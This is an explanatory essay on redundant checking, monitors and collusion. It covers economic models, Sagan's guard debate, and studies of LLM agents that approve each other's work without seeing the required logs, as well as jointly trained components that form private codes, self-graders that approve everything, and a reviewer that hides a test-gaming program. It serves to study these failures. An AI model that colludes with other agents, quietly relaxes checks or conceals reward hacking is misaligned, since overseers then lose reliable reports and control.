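Whether adding monitors makes the team as a whole better or worse depends on how the effort of checking rises as the miss rate falls. If every halving of the miss rate takes the same effort, the benefit of extra monitors and the loss from each one checking less cancel exactly. For example, suppose errors occur 20% of the time, a missed error carries a penalty of 100, and achieving a miss rate of m takes −ln(m) in effort. A single monitor chooses a miss rate of 5%, two monitors choose 22% each, and three choose 37% each. In all three cases, the total effort is the same and an error gets through 1% of the time.

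Adding monitors reduces failures if each successive halving of a monitor's miss rate takes more effort than the last. This holds when the size of m × c″(m) / c′(m) is greater than 1, where m is the miss rate and c(m) is the effort needed to achieve it. If it is less than 1, adding monitors makes failures more common. Under the earlier multiplication rule, each reviewer's miss rate stayed at 10% however many reviewers there were, but these monitors' miss rates would change as more were added.

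### Shared costs and a poor equilibrium

Free-riding disappears if members share the burden of effort as well as the benefits. In the team theory of economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, every member has the same payoff, and everyone's effort reduces it. A reviewer who skips a check worth 6 to save effort worth 1 therefore makes herself 5 worse off. AI agents are in the same position if they are scored on one total that subtracts the computing used by the whole team.

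Such a team can still end up without any checking. Suppose a worker's output contains an error with probability 0.3, and an undetected error costs the team 10. The worker can document the work at a cost of 1, and a checker can inspect it at a cost of 1. Inspection finds every error in documented work and none in undocumented work. Both receive the following team payoff:

| | Checker inspects | Checker does not inspect |
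|---|---|---|
| Worker documents | −2 | −4 |
| Worker does not document | −4 | −3 |

If they do neither, they lose 3 on average (0.3 × 10). If they do both, they use up 2 and lose nothing to errors. If only one of them acts, they use up 1 with no benefit and still lose 3 on average.

The team does best when the worker documents and the checker inspects, and neither would want to stop. But when neither is doing their part, a worker who starts documenting alone lowers the team's payoff from −3 to −4, and so does a checker who starts inspecting alone. Game theorists call both outcomes equilibria because neither member can improve on them by changing alone. A team in the worse equilibrium stays there even though its members want exactly the same thing.

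The outcome depends on what the worker and checker expect of each other. Inspecting lowers the payoff by 1 but avoids a loss of 3 if the work is documented, so it is worth doing if the checker thinks documentation is more than one third likely. Likewise, documenting is worth doing if the worker thinks inspection is more than one third likely. Raising the loss from an undetected error to 100 lowers this threshold to one in thirty, but "neither" remains an equilibrium, because documentation prevents no errors if nobody reads it.

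The two problems therefore need different remedies. In the documentation game, a manager can tell both players to start on Monday, and they will do so because neither gains by stopping. The same instruction would fail with the ten reviewers, because each is better off ignoring it while the others follow it.

### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes.

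An added component can introduce a common-mode error, a fault that disables all the others. Sagan's example is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures also destroy the remaining engines, perhaps by starting a fire. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that each engine has a 10% chance of failing and that the aircraft can fly on one. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis to settle on two engines for the 777. Similarly, each guard added at a nuclear site might be working for the attackers.

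Sagan's second reason is social shirking, in which people become less reliable because they believe that others will cover for them. He thinks engineers overlook it because mechanical parts, unlike people, do not know that they have backups.

The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Four senior managers at the manufacturer first supported a delay, then changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second O-ring, which the cold had also affected. This is only one reading of the decision. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal.

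Shirking is hard to identify from an accident alone. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, discusses the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but a blind spot they all shared would have produced the same crash. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people directly as they did a routine error-checking task. They started from the idea that people's effort in a redundant system depends on how reliable they think the other parts are.

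Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but objected that nobody had public data on how strongly. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn multiplied instead of subtracting, so that each added guard leaves the guards with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under these assumptions.

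| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | 99.9% |

The collapse at six guards results entirely from the choice to subtract. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think guards become useless after the first few.

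Bunn also gave reasons why each guard might be more effective in a larger force. Guards at some US plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. A larger force also makes it possible to have two people present for every critical task, and one traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five. But he also added some risks, such as longer shifts and hurried background checks. He wanted to settle the question with mock attacks, which US nuclear sites already stage. However, the defenders know when a mock attack is coming, so shirking may be least visible there.

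In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Officials in the model hire guards as long as they think security is too low. In the part on common-mode error, their capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, so infiltration becomes more likely as the force grows. Security rises at first, then falls before it reaches the target, and the officials respond by hiring even more guards.

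Only infiltration made the system backfire by itself. Shirking wasted money and worsened the damage from infiltrators, while overcompensation did not reduce security directly but left the system more exposed to infiltration. The simulation therefore supports two of Sagan's three hypotheses. For shirking, it supports the claim that redundancy becomes inefficient, not that its benefit is reversed. Because the results follow from assumptions such as a fixed capacity for supervision, the simulation tests Sagan's logic, not real guards. In another reply, *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argued that Sagan's original article had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

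Norman added a fourth mechanism to Sagan's list. When a security rule gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers get around it. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets and write long passwords on notes, because finishing on time is a certain benefit and the danger is remote. They care about the organisation's goal and are not avoiding effort. A recent experiment with AI agents produced similar behaviour.

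### Two agents that approve work they have not seen

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduces a game in which two language-model agents check each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the game and describes its rules. A run has ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves a separate task, such as deciding whether a piece of code contains a bug, and the software logs every tool the agent uses. The agents then exchange messages for five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

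An agent may accept only on the basis of the other agent's complete, unaltered log. A log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but each message can hold at most 200, so only about 1,000 characters get through in five rounds. Because the complete log never arrives, the rule requires the agent to reject.

Both agents receive the same reward, 10 points for each of the two verdicts that is correct. An agent therefore earns nothing for rejecting sound work, even if it followed the rule. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory. Their instructions are to maximise the total reward while complying with the rule.

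Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. Without the log, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. The model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely solves 87% of its tasks, so accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. An agent doesn't need to do this arithmetic to discover that accepting earns more.

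The agent stops checking because its reward counts correct verdicts and ignores how it reached them. An agent that accepts everything is right 87% of the time but misses every error. This differs from free-riding and the documentation game because the agent loses nothing by giving a verdict, and accepting earns more reward whatever the other agent does.

Across the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested, the agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs. They call this collusion, although it does not require a secret agreement. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which an agent rejected its partner's work, as the rule required, and learned each time that the work had been correct. By the fourth episode, it had written in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted the work.

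An agent's notes predict when it will start accepting without the log. Of 100 agents running Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first did so. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 97.2% and 0%.

The reward does not fully determine what a model does. On ten of the task sequences, two agents running Gemma 4 31B both accepted without the log in 14% of episodes, while two running Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 82%. Both models had a strong incentive to accept, since Gemma's success rate on the tasks was 86% and Claude's was 91.5%.

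One might keep the reward and add a penalty for approving faulty work. Let accepting earn +1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty, where λ is the extra penalty. Let rejecting earn −1 if the work is correct and +1 if it is faulty. On average, accepting then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) and rejecting earns 1 − 2p. Accepting is better if p is above

p* = (2 + λ) / (4 + λ).

Without a penalty, p* is one half. If the other agent is right 87% of the time, the penalty λ must be more than about 11 to make rejection the better choice. At 95% it must be more than 36, and at 99% more than 196. As the agents become more accurate, a fixed penalty therefore becomes too small to make rejection the better choice.

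A checker's verdict is useful only if it changes when the work is faulty. Accepting work from a component that is right 99% of the time is often sensible, but if the checker always accepts on that basis, an operator who already knows the component's average accuracy learns nothing from the verdict.

However, an obedient agent is no more useful under the message limit. It rejects everything, so its miss rate is 0 and its false alarm rate is 1. The game measures whether agents keep to a rule under pressure, but cannot show how well they would check work they could see. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation when nobody can follow the rule.

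### What happens when the reward stops?

Cahyono is mainly concerned that the agents carry on after the reason for adapting has gone. He ran a shorter version of the game with two rounds of messages, using GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each model, he saved 15 histories when a pair had accepted each other's work twice, then resumed each one under different conditions.

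After a notice that rewards had ended, both agents in a pair still accepted in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes for the three models. Pairs that had never received a reward never both accepted. Erasing both agents' memories also brought the rate to zero, so the reward starts the behaviour and the agents' memory of earlier episodes sustains it.

A penalty had little effect. Cahyono took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the log, while the original reward continued. Accepting then scores 10p − 10, which is below zero unless the other agent is always right, so rejecting scores higher. Yet the pairs kept accepting in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes. An audit message naming the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19%, but the others stayed above 80%. The incentive argument is a better explanation of why the agents start accepting than of why they continue, although the penalty lasted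 for only four episodes.

When one agent was replaced with a fresh copy, the remaining agent still accepted most of the time. The fresh copy always refused if the reward had stopped, but gradually learned to accept if the reward continued. In that case, with two of the three models, the pair relapsed faster than two fresh agents would have.

Making the rule possible to follow was the most effective change. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, and planted faulty work for one agent to review. Agents that had been approving unseen work now accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases, about as rarely as agents with no memory. So they could still check, and did once they received the logs. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, agents that had accepted work without the log also admitted this to an auditor every time, even though their partner lost points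 as a result. This behaviour looks more like that of Norman's dedicated workers than that of conspirators.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

Luo and colleagues left the game as it was and retrained the agents. Their method, PROVE, gives a verdict the following training reward:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
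| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whatever the quality of the work. These rewards don't depend on the probability p, so there is no penalty to adjust as workers improve. A correct verdict based on the log earns +1, so rejecting everything is not the best policy. A simple program decides whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and checking that at least 99% of them appear word for word in the messages. Luo and colleagues also score the agent's work on its own tasks separately, because training only the reviewing made the agents worse at those tasks.

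They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The share of individual verdicts in which an agent accepted without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training.

During the test, the trained agents still received the original reward and feedback. Because they kept rejecting, they were told 164 times that a rejection had been wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. They less often wrote notes relaxing the rule, and when they did, they accepted in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. The change also held with an untrained partner. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner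 accepted about as often as before.

These results come from one model and one game, in which refusing was always right. Luo and colleagues also tested the agents without the tight message limit, so the complete log could get through, and the improvement was much smaller. Untrained agents sent the complete log only half the time and trained agents 58.5% of the time, a difference that could be chance. When the log arrived, both accepted in about 92% of cases. When it did not, untrained agents still accepted in 95 of 100 cases, and trained agents in 66 of 83.

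Some of those 66 acceptances were close to legitimate. In 24, the whole log had arrived in a slightly different format that the program did not recognise, and in another 18, at least 90% of it had arrived. In the other 24, less than 90% had arrived. Training had made the agents very reliable at refusing when no log could arrive, but much less reliable when they had to judge for themselves whether the evidence was complete.

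## What happens when worker and checker are trained together?

PROVE used a fixed program to decide whether the complete log had arrived, so training could not change the standard the agents had to meet. In joint training, developers adjust several components together, often including the checker, to improve one shared score. The score can then rise without the work improving. The components can make errors that cancel out or develop a code that only they can decode, or the checker can approve everything.

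When worker and checker are trained together, what researchers call collusion also doesn't require a secret agreement. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each in a direction that raises the score, so a step that only makes the work look better counts as much as one that improves it.

### Errors that cancel out

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, much as a vote combines the answers of several reviewers. Developers usually train each model separately, from different random starting weights, and combine them afterwards. They could instead train the models together to directly reduce the error of the average, which is the error that matters. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Five copies of ResNet-18, a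 standard image-recognition network, together classified 68.1% of test images correctly after independent training, but only 62.7% after joint training. Ensembles of seven other designs also did worse after joint training, by between 4 and 14 percentage points.

The explanation starts from an identity that dates from the 1990s. Let y be the correct value, f_j the prediction of model j, and f̄ the average prediction. Each model's error has two parts:

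f_j − y = (f_j − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(f_j − y)² = (f_j − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(f_j − f̄)(f̄ − y).

Now average this over all the models. The last term disappears, because the models' deviations from their own average add up to zero. The left side becomes the average individual error. On the right are the ensemble error, (f̄ − y)², and the average of (f_j − f̄)², which measures how far the predictions spread around their average. This spread is the ensemble's diversity, so

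diversity = average individual error − ensemble error.

Joint training minimises the ensemble error, which equals the average individual error minus diversity. If the average individual error and diversity rise by the same amount, the ensemble error does not change.

Suppose the correct value is 10 and two models both predict 9. Training then shifts one prediction up by 3 and the other down by 3:

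| Predictions | Average prediction | Ensemble error | Average individual error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 and 6 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The individual errors in the second row are 4 and 16, which average 10. Both models have become worse and the ensemble has not improved, but the models now appear very different. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. Anyone who took disagreement as a sign of independent judgement would prefer the second pair.

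More generally, if the models predict 9 + c and 9 − c, the average individual error is 1 + c² and the diversity is c². Independent training penalises any shift c, because it minimises the individual errors. Joint training does not penalise it at all. Jeffares and colleagues studied the range between the two by minimising

average individual error − β × diversity,

where β = 0 is independent training and β = 1 is joint training. In the example, this equals 1 + (1 − β)c², so the penalty on c shrinks as β grows and vanishes at β = 1. If β is above 1, training can lower the score without limit just by making c larger. In experiments on four sets of numerical data, diversity stayed low for most values of β and rose steeply close to 1, often to well above the ensemble's own error.

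The lack of a penalty allows such shifts but doesn't explain why training produces them. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that diversity is easier to increase than accuracy. In their image experiments, joint training raised diversity early and reduced individual errors only later. They also show that, for squared errors, training with a given β is equivalent to giving each model a target that overcorrects for the ensemble's current error. When the ensemble predicts 9 and the correct value is 10, the target is 11 at β = 0.75 and 19 at β = 0.99, and it grows without limit as β approaches 1.

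Two further tests support this account. Jeffares and colleagues first removed any constant offset from each model's predictions, which leaves the ensemble's average unchanged. This typically eliminated about half of the diversity in jointly trained ensembles, so much of the difference between the models was a fixed shift up or down. They then removed some of the models at random. In the example, losing the model that predicts 6 raises the ensemble error from 1 to 4, and losing the one that predicts 12 raises it to 16, whereas losing one of two models that both predict 9 changes nothing. In the real ensembles, removing models also raised the error much more when β was close to 1, so those models no longer serve as backups for one another.

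Even if the offsets cancel, a jointly trained ensemble may do worse than a single model trained in the usual way. An ensemble's advantage comes from models that make different errors, and jointly trained models amount to a single prediction presented as several. In image classification, jointly trained ensembles had a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data. However, on one dataset collected from Facebook, joint training barely affected the error on new data, apparently because a single feature carried almost all the useful information and diversity had nothing to add.

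Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent collusion by leaving out a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the models at each training step, so that the models could not rely on each other's offsets. This reduced apparent diversity, but each model learned from only part of the data and became weaker, which cancelled the benefit. Partly joint training may have some use, since a value of β between 0 and 1 gave the lowest error on new data with one small type of network. These experiments used image classifiers and numerical predictions, not language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the identity holds for any set of averaged numbers, so disagreement between jointly trained components is poor evidence that they are independent.

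### Private codes

Joint training can also undermine a check when the components do different jobs, unlike the models in an ensemble, and one depends on the other's output. An example is selective rationalisation, a method introduced in 2016 to explain the decisions of text classifiers. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a text, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. If the predictor labels a beer review as positive after seeing only "huge tan head", a reader knows which words the label was based on. The predictor also acts as a check on the selector, since it should fail if the selected words are irrelevant.

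Developers train the selector and predictor together to make the predictor accurate, with a limit on how many words the selector may pick. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how the pair can meet this goal without selecting any evidence, a failure researchers call degeneration. For example, the selector can pick a comma from every text in one class and a full stop from every text in the other. The predictor then classifies every text correctly from the shortest possible selection, but the selection doesn't explain the classification, because the selector has worked out the class from the full text and used the punctuation mark to signal it.

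*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) shows that a better-informed selector can make the problem worse. The task was to decide whether a review from a beer website was positive about the beer's appearance. In one version, a separate classifier first read the whole review and gave its predicted label to the selector. The table shows results when the selector could pick 10% of the words. Precision is the share of selected words that human annotators had marked as relevant.

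| System | Accuracy of the label | Precision of the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Original method with an opponent | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Selector receives the predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Selector receives the predicted label, with an opponent | 86.2% | 85.7% |

A classifier that read the full reviews was right 87.6% of the time. The third system comes close to that and is the most accurate of the four, but its explanations are by far the worst. Even its precision of 68.4% may overstate their quality, because the annotators marked whole sentences, so a full stop at the end of a relevant sentence counts as a correct selection.

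The paper's remedy is an adversarial third network, the opponent, which reads only the words that the selector left out and is rewarded for predicting the same label from them. Training penalises the selector unless the opponent does worse than the predictor by a set margin. If the selector sends only a full stop, phrases such as "pretty gross" and "swamp water" stay in the remaining text, and the opponent can easily tell that the review is negative. The selector can avoid the penalty only by moving those phrases into its selection, where the predictor and the human reader can see them.

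This remedy reduced the problem but did not remove it. On a harder set of reviews that discussed only appearance, the selector could pick about eight words on average. When the selector received the predicted label and trained without an opponent, a network reading only the leftover words was right 85.8% of the time. With the opponent, this fell to 73.6%, still well above the 51% expected from guessing. Eight words may be too few to hold every clue in a review. People who read the leftover words said they could not judge the review in 54% of cases, compared with 43.5% under the original method.

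Chang and colleagues proposed using a rival selector as the opponent. To find evidence that a review is positive, one selector picks words from positive reviews and the rival picks words from negative ones, while another network tries to tell their selections apart. Both selectors can find full stops easily, so choosing them does not help the network distinguish the selections. The rival has much more difficulty finding praise for the beer's appearance in a negative review. Chang and colleagues conclude that meaningless codes cannot be the best strategy in this game. However, their proof treats a text as an unordered collection of words and assumes that the words occur, and are selected, independently of one another, which is not true of real sentences.

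Later researchers mostly tried to stop degeneration by giving the networks more information from the full text. According to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), these methods still sometimes fail because nobody had properly explained where the codes come from. A classifier can learn a misleading pattern from the data, for example if positive reviews contain more full stops. Liu and colleagues found that the selector can also create such a pattern when the data contain none.

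Suppose half of the reviews in a dataset are positive, and every review contains both a comma and a full stop, so neither mark reveals anything about the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pick the full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and the comma in the rest. When the predictor receives a full stop, the review is positive 60% of the time, so the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a positive sign. The selector then scores better by picking full stops from positive reviews more often, which makes the sign more reliable. This continues until the selector picks the full stop in every positive review and the comma in every negative one. In the original data, P(label | mark) = P(label), but the predictor only sees data that have passed through the selector, where P(label | mark, selector) can differ from P(label).

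To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review without any reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these arbitrary selections still labelled about 95% of the training reviews correctly. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, was right only about 58% of the time when given the same selections, so the selections contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did poorly on new reviews. It could have reached 95% by memorising accidental details of the training set, even if the selector had created no consistent code.

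A second experiment, by Liu and colleagues, gives better evidence. They trained an attacker to pick words from each review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can fool it by picking a full stop from a negative review. The attacker succeeded very often against the ordinary system, which suggests that the predictor relied on patterns found in both positive and negative reviews. They then trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative by giving each label a probability of one half. The attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

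The explanations also improved. Liu and colleagues measured how well the selected words matched those marked by people, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of relevant words found. The score rose by 0.9 to 9 points in all nine comparisons on beer reviews. They used a single random seed for these text experiments, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The attacker can also pick real criticism from a positive review, which teaches the predictor to ignore relevant evidence. Liu and colleagues argue that this does limited damage. If positive phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor should still classify them as positive with at least 75% confidence.

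### A model that grades itself

If a single model does the work and also checks it, the two roles don't need a code, because the model can raise its score by becoming a more lenient checker. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, observed what happens when nothing prevents this. They trained a language model from the company Cohere to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model had turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The Cohere model wrote an answer, then judged it against each item, and its reward increased with the number of items it marked as satisfied.

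Dash and colleagues measured real progress separately with IFEval, a public test of 541 prompts whose requirements a simple program can verify, for example by counting words. The program's verdicts are external ground truth, meaning evidence of correctness that does not come from the components being trained. The model followed 73.9% of the instructions before training and 55.1% after 400 steps.

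Suppose the model's answers satisfy 70% of checklist items. As a checker, it approves 90% of the items that its answers satisfy and 30% of those they fail. Its average reward is then 0.72 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training could change this in several ways:

| Change | Items really satisfied | Failed items approved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 0.72 |
| Better answers | 80% | 30% | 0.78 |
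| More lenient checking | 70% | 60% | 0.81 |
| Approve everything | any share | 100% | 1.00 |

In the last row, the checker also approves every item that the answers satisfy. If a separate model with fixed weights does the checking, training cannot make that model more lenient, though the worker can still learn to produce errors that the checker misses. When both roles use the same weights, a single update can improve the answers or relax the standard, and the reward does not show which happened. Once the checker approves everything, good and bad answers earn the same reward, so training no longer favours the good ones. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. It is a form of verifier collapse, in which a trained checker drifts into giving nearly the same verdict on everything.

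They also blame the common origin of the worker and the checker. A model is most likely to overrate the answers it is most likely to write, so its checking is weakest on the answers it has to check.

Another experiment helps separate the two causes. The checker was a copy of the original model, and its weights stayed fixed while the worker was trained. After 200 steps, the worker scored 73.8%, almost exactly where it had started. It reached 82.4% with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI as the checker, and 87.2% with the rule-based program. The checker with the same origin was too weak to improve the worker, but it did no harm. Performance fell only when the checker's weights changed along with the worker's. This comparison is rough, because the joint training run, which ended at 55.1%, was twice as long.

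Dash and colleagues added four safeguards to stop the collapse:

- They trained the model's checking on examples with known correct verdicts.
- They added recent answers from the model itself, which it had judged several times. An item counted as satisfied if at least 75% of the verdicts were "yes" and as failed if no more than 37.5% were. They left out the items in between.
- They penalised "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed at least one checklist item.
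- They based the reward on several verdicts per item instead of one.

With known examples, three verdicts per item and a strong penalty, the model scored 74.8% on IFEval. A weaker penalty raised this to 75.6%, adding the model's own recent answers raised it to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts instead of three raised it to 77.0%. The strong penalty had probably made the checker approve too little good work.

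The safeguards therefore turned a large loss into a small gain, but these runs lasted only 100 steps, too few to show whether the checker would stay stable for the 400 steps over which the unprotected model declined. The gain was also far smaller than with an external checker.

The known examples are probably the most important of the four safeguards, because only their standard comes from outside the model. The penalty applies only if the model rejects its own answer on at least one item, so it would disappear if the collapse were complete. The model's verdicts on its recent answers would also all be "yes", and collecting more verdicts would not help. Methods that reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers also lack an outside standard.

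### When the checker has to match real test results

Scoring every verdict against an outside standard removes the checker's reward for leniency. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Both rewards depended on running the programs against known tests. When writing, the model earned 1 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise. When checking, it gave each program in a pair a score between 0 and 1, and its reward depended on how close that score was to the true result, which was 1 for a correct program and 0 for a faulty one. A checker that approved everything would earn nothing on faulty programs. Even so, Singh and colleagues describe two ways this training can collapse.

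In the first failure, called the Safe Bet Collapse, an unskilled checker can get stuck giving every program a score of 0.5 before it becomes competent. Suppose the checker's reward for each program is 1 − |v − y|, where v is its score and y is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if not. A score of 0.5 then always earns 0.5. If half of the programs are correct and the checker cannot yet tell which, a firm guess of 0 or 1 also earns 0.5 on average, so the checker has no reason to commit. A checker that could judge 60% of programs correctly would earn 0.6 on average by committing, so hedging is not the best strategy for a competent checker.

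To discourage the checker from hedging, Singh and colleagues rewarded it only when its score was within 0.2 of the true result. A score of 0.5 then earns nothing, while a firm guess still earns an average reward of 0.5. This pushes the checker to commit, and once it does, any improvement in its judgement raises its reward.

In the other failure, the Empty Solution Loop, the model writes empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to judge. Suppose the writing and checking rewards count equally. A model that solves 30% of its problems and earns 0.6 on average for checking has a total of 0.9. If it submits only empty programs, it earns 0 for writing but 1 for checking, because it can correctly score every program 0. Its total rises to 1. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the checker only on pairs in which at least one program was correct, so submitting only empty programs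 earns no checking reward.

The tests confirm that all the model's verdicts in this loop are true, but the work it is checking is useless. External ground truth for the verdicts is therefore not enough if the worker is also rewarded for the checker's success, because the worker can then make its output easier to check instead of better.

With these two safeguards, joint training helped. Singh and colleagues compared their model with one trained the usual way, only to write programs. Both had eight attempts per problem during training. The usual method used all eight for writing, while theirs used four for writing and four for checking. Their model still solved more problems with a single program, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three sets of coding problems.

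Joint training also produced better checking than the same training on programs the model had written before training began. As the writer improves, its mistakes change, and a checker trained only on old programs is never trained on the new mistakes. A checker kept entirely separate may therefore fall behind the worker.

These results come from one model with four billion parameters, trained for 150 steps on problems with reliable tests. The tests define what counts as correct for both the writer and the checker, so if they omit a case, like leap years in the earlier example, both can miss the same errors.

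## Can components notice that their shared objective is wrong?

Even when tests define what counts as correct, a capable checker might notice a gap in them, because it can read a program that passes them and see that no customer would want it. Whether it has any reason to report the gap depends on how the designers measure its success.

Let U be the objective on which the designers score every component, and let V be what they actually want. U and V usually rise together, which is why the designers chose U. The difficult cases are outputs that raise U but lower V, because a checker scored only on U lowers its own score by reporting them.

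### A reviewer scored by the tests

Suppose one language model writes a billing program and another reviews it. Both earn one point for each test the final version passes, out of 100. The reviewer spots every flaw, and the writer fixes whatever the reviewer reports. The table shows three versions of the program, each with a different flaw.

| Flaw | Tests passed if the reviewer stays silent | Tests passed after the fix | Reviewer's gain from reporting |
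|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on an empty basket | 94 | 96 | +2 |
| Ignores leap years, which no test covers | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers | 100 | 96 | −4 |

The reviewer reports the crash. It gains nothing by mentioning leap years, so it won't if doing so takes any effort. The stored answers may harm customers most, but reporting them loses four points. A more skilled reviewer, or ten more reviewers with the same reward, would have the same reason to stay silent. Anyone who judged this reviewer by the errors that the tests catch would still think it diligent.

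Designers can't easily write a score that anticipates every such trick. In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward is too complex to write down, so the agent optimises a proxy. Given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment the agent will act in. In the billing example, this means the designers knew what they wanted when they wrote the tests, but not which shortcuts the writer would find.

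Trained models do not always follow their incentives, as the agents that confessed in Cahyono's pilot showed. A reviewer may have honest habits from earlier training. But if developers keep training it on U, they penalise those habits whenever honesty lowers the score.

### Treating the score as evidence

The main reply to this argument is to give the reviewer a different goal. Suppose the reviewer aims at V, is unsure what V is, and treats U as evidence about V. A perfect test score is then evidence that the program is good, but much weaker evidence if the program has stored the answers.

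*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) formalises how a machine can infer a range of possible true rewards from the reward its designer wrote and the situation the designer had in mind. The machine can then act cautiously where those possible rewards differ widely. For example, tests written for honest programs are good evidence of an honest program's value, but very weak evidence of the value of a program that recognises test inputs.

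*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about what is best for people can give a machine a reason to let them overrule it. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows the action's value.

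The reviewer has a similar choice between approving a program, blocking it and reporting it to the designers. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the program is worth 10 to them and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Approving is then worth 4 on average, and blocking is worth 0. Reporting is worth 7, because the designers will accept the program if it is good and reject it if it is harmful. In general, the gain from asking over the better of the other two options is the smaller of

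E[V | V > 0] × P(V > 0) and E[−V | V < 0] × P(V < 0).

The first is the value the reviewer would lose by always blocking, and the second is the harm it would do by always approving. In the example they are 7 and 3, so asking gains 3. If the person always chooses correctly, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if the split is 99% to 1%.

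### What this reply assumes

The reviewer must aim at V. Telling a model that the tests are imperfect doesn't achieve this if training still rewards it for the number of tests passed. The reviewer must also be able to learn more about V by asking. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a machine that cannot learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if it were certain of its average guess.

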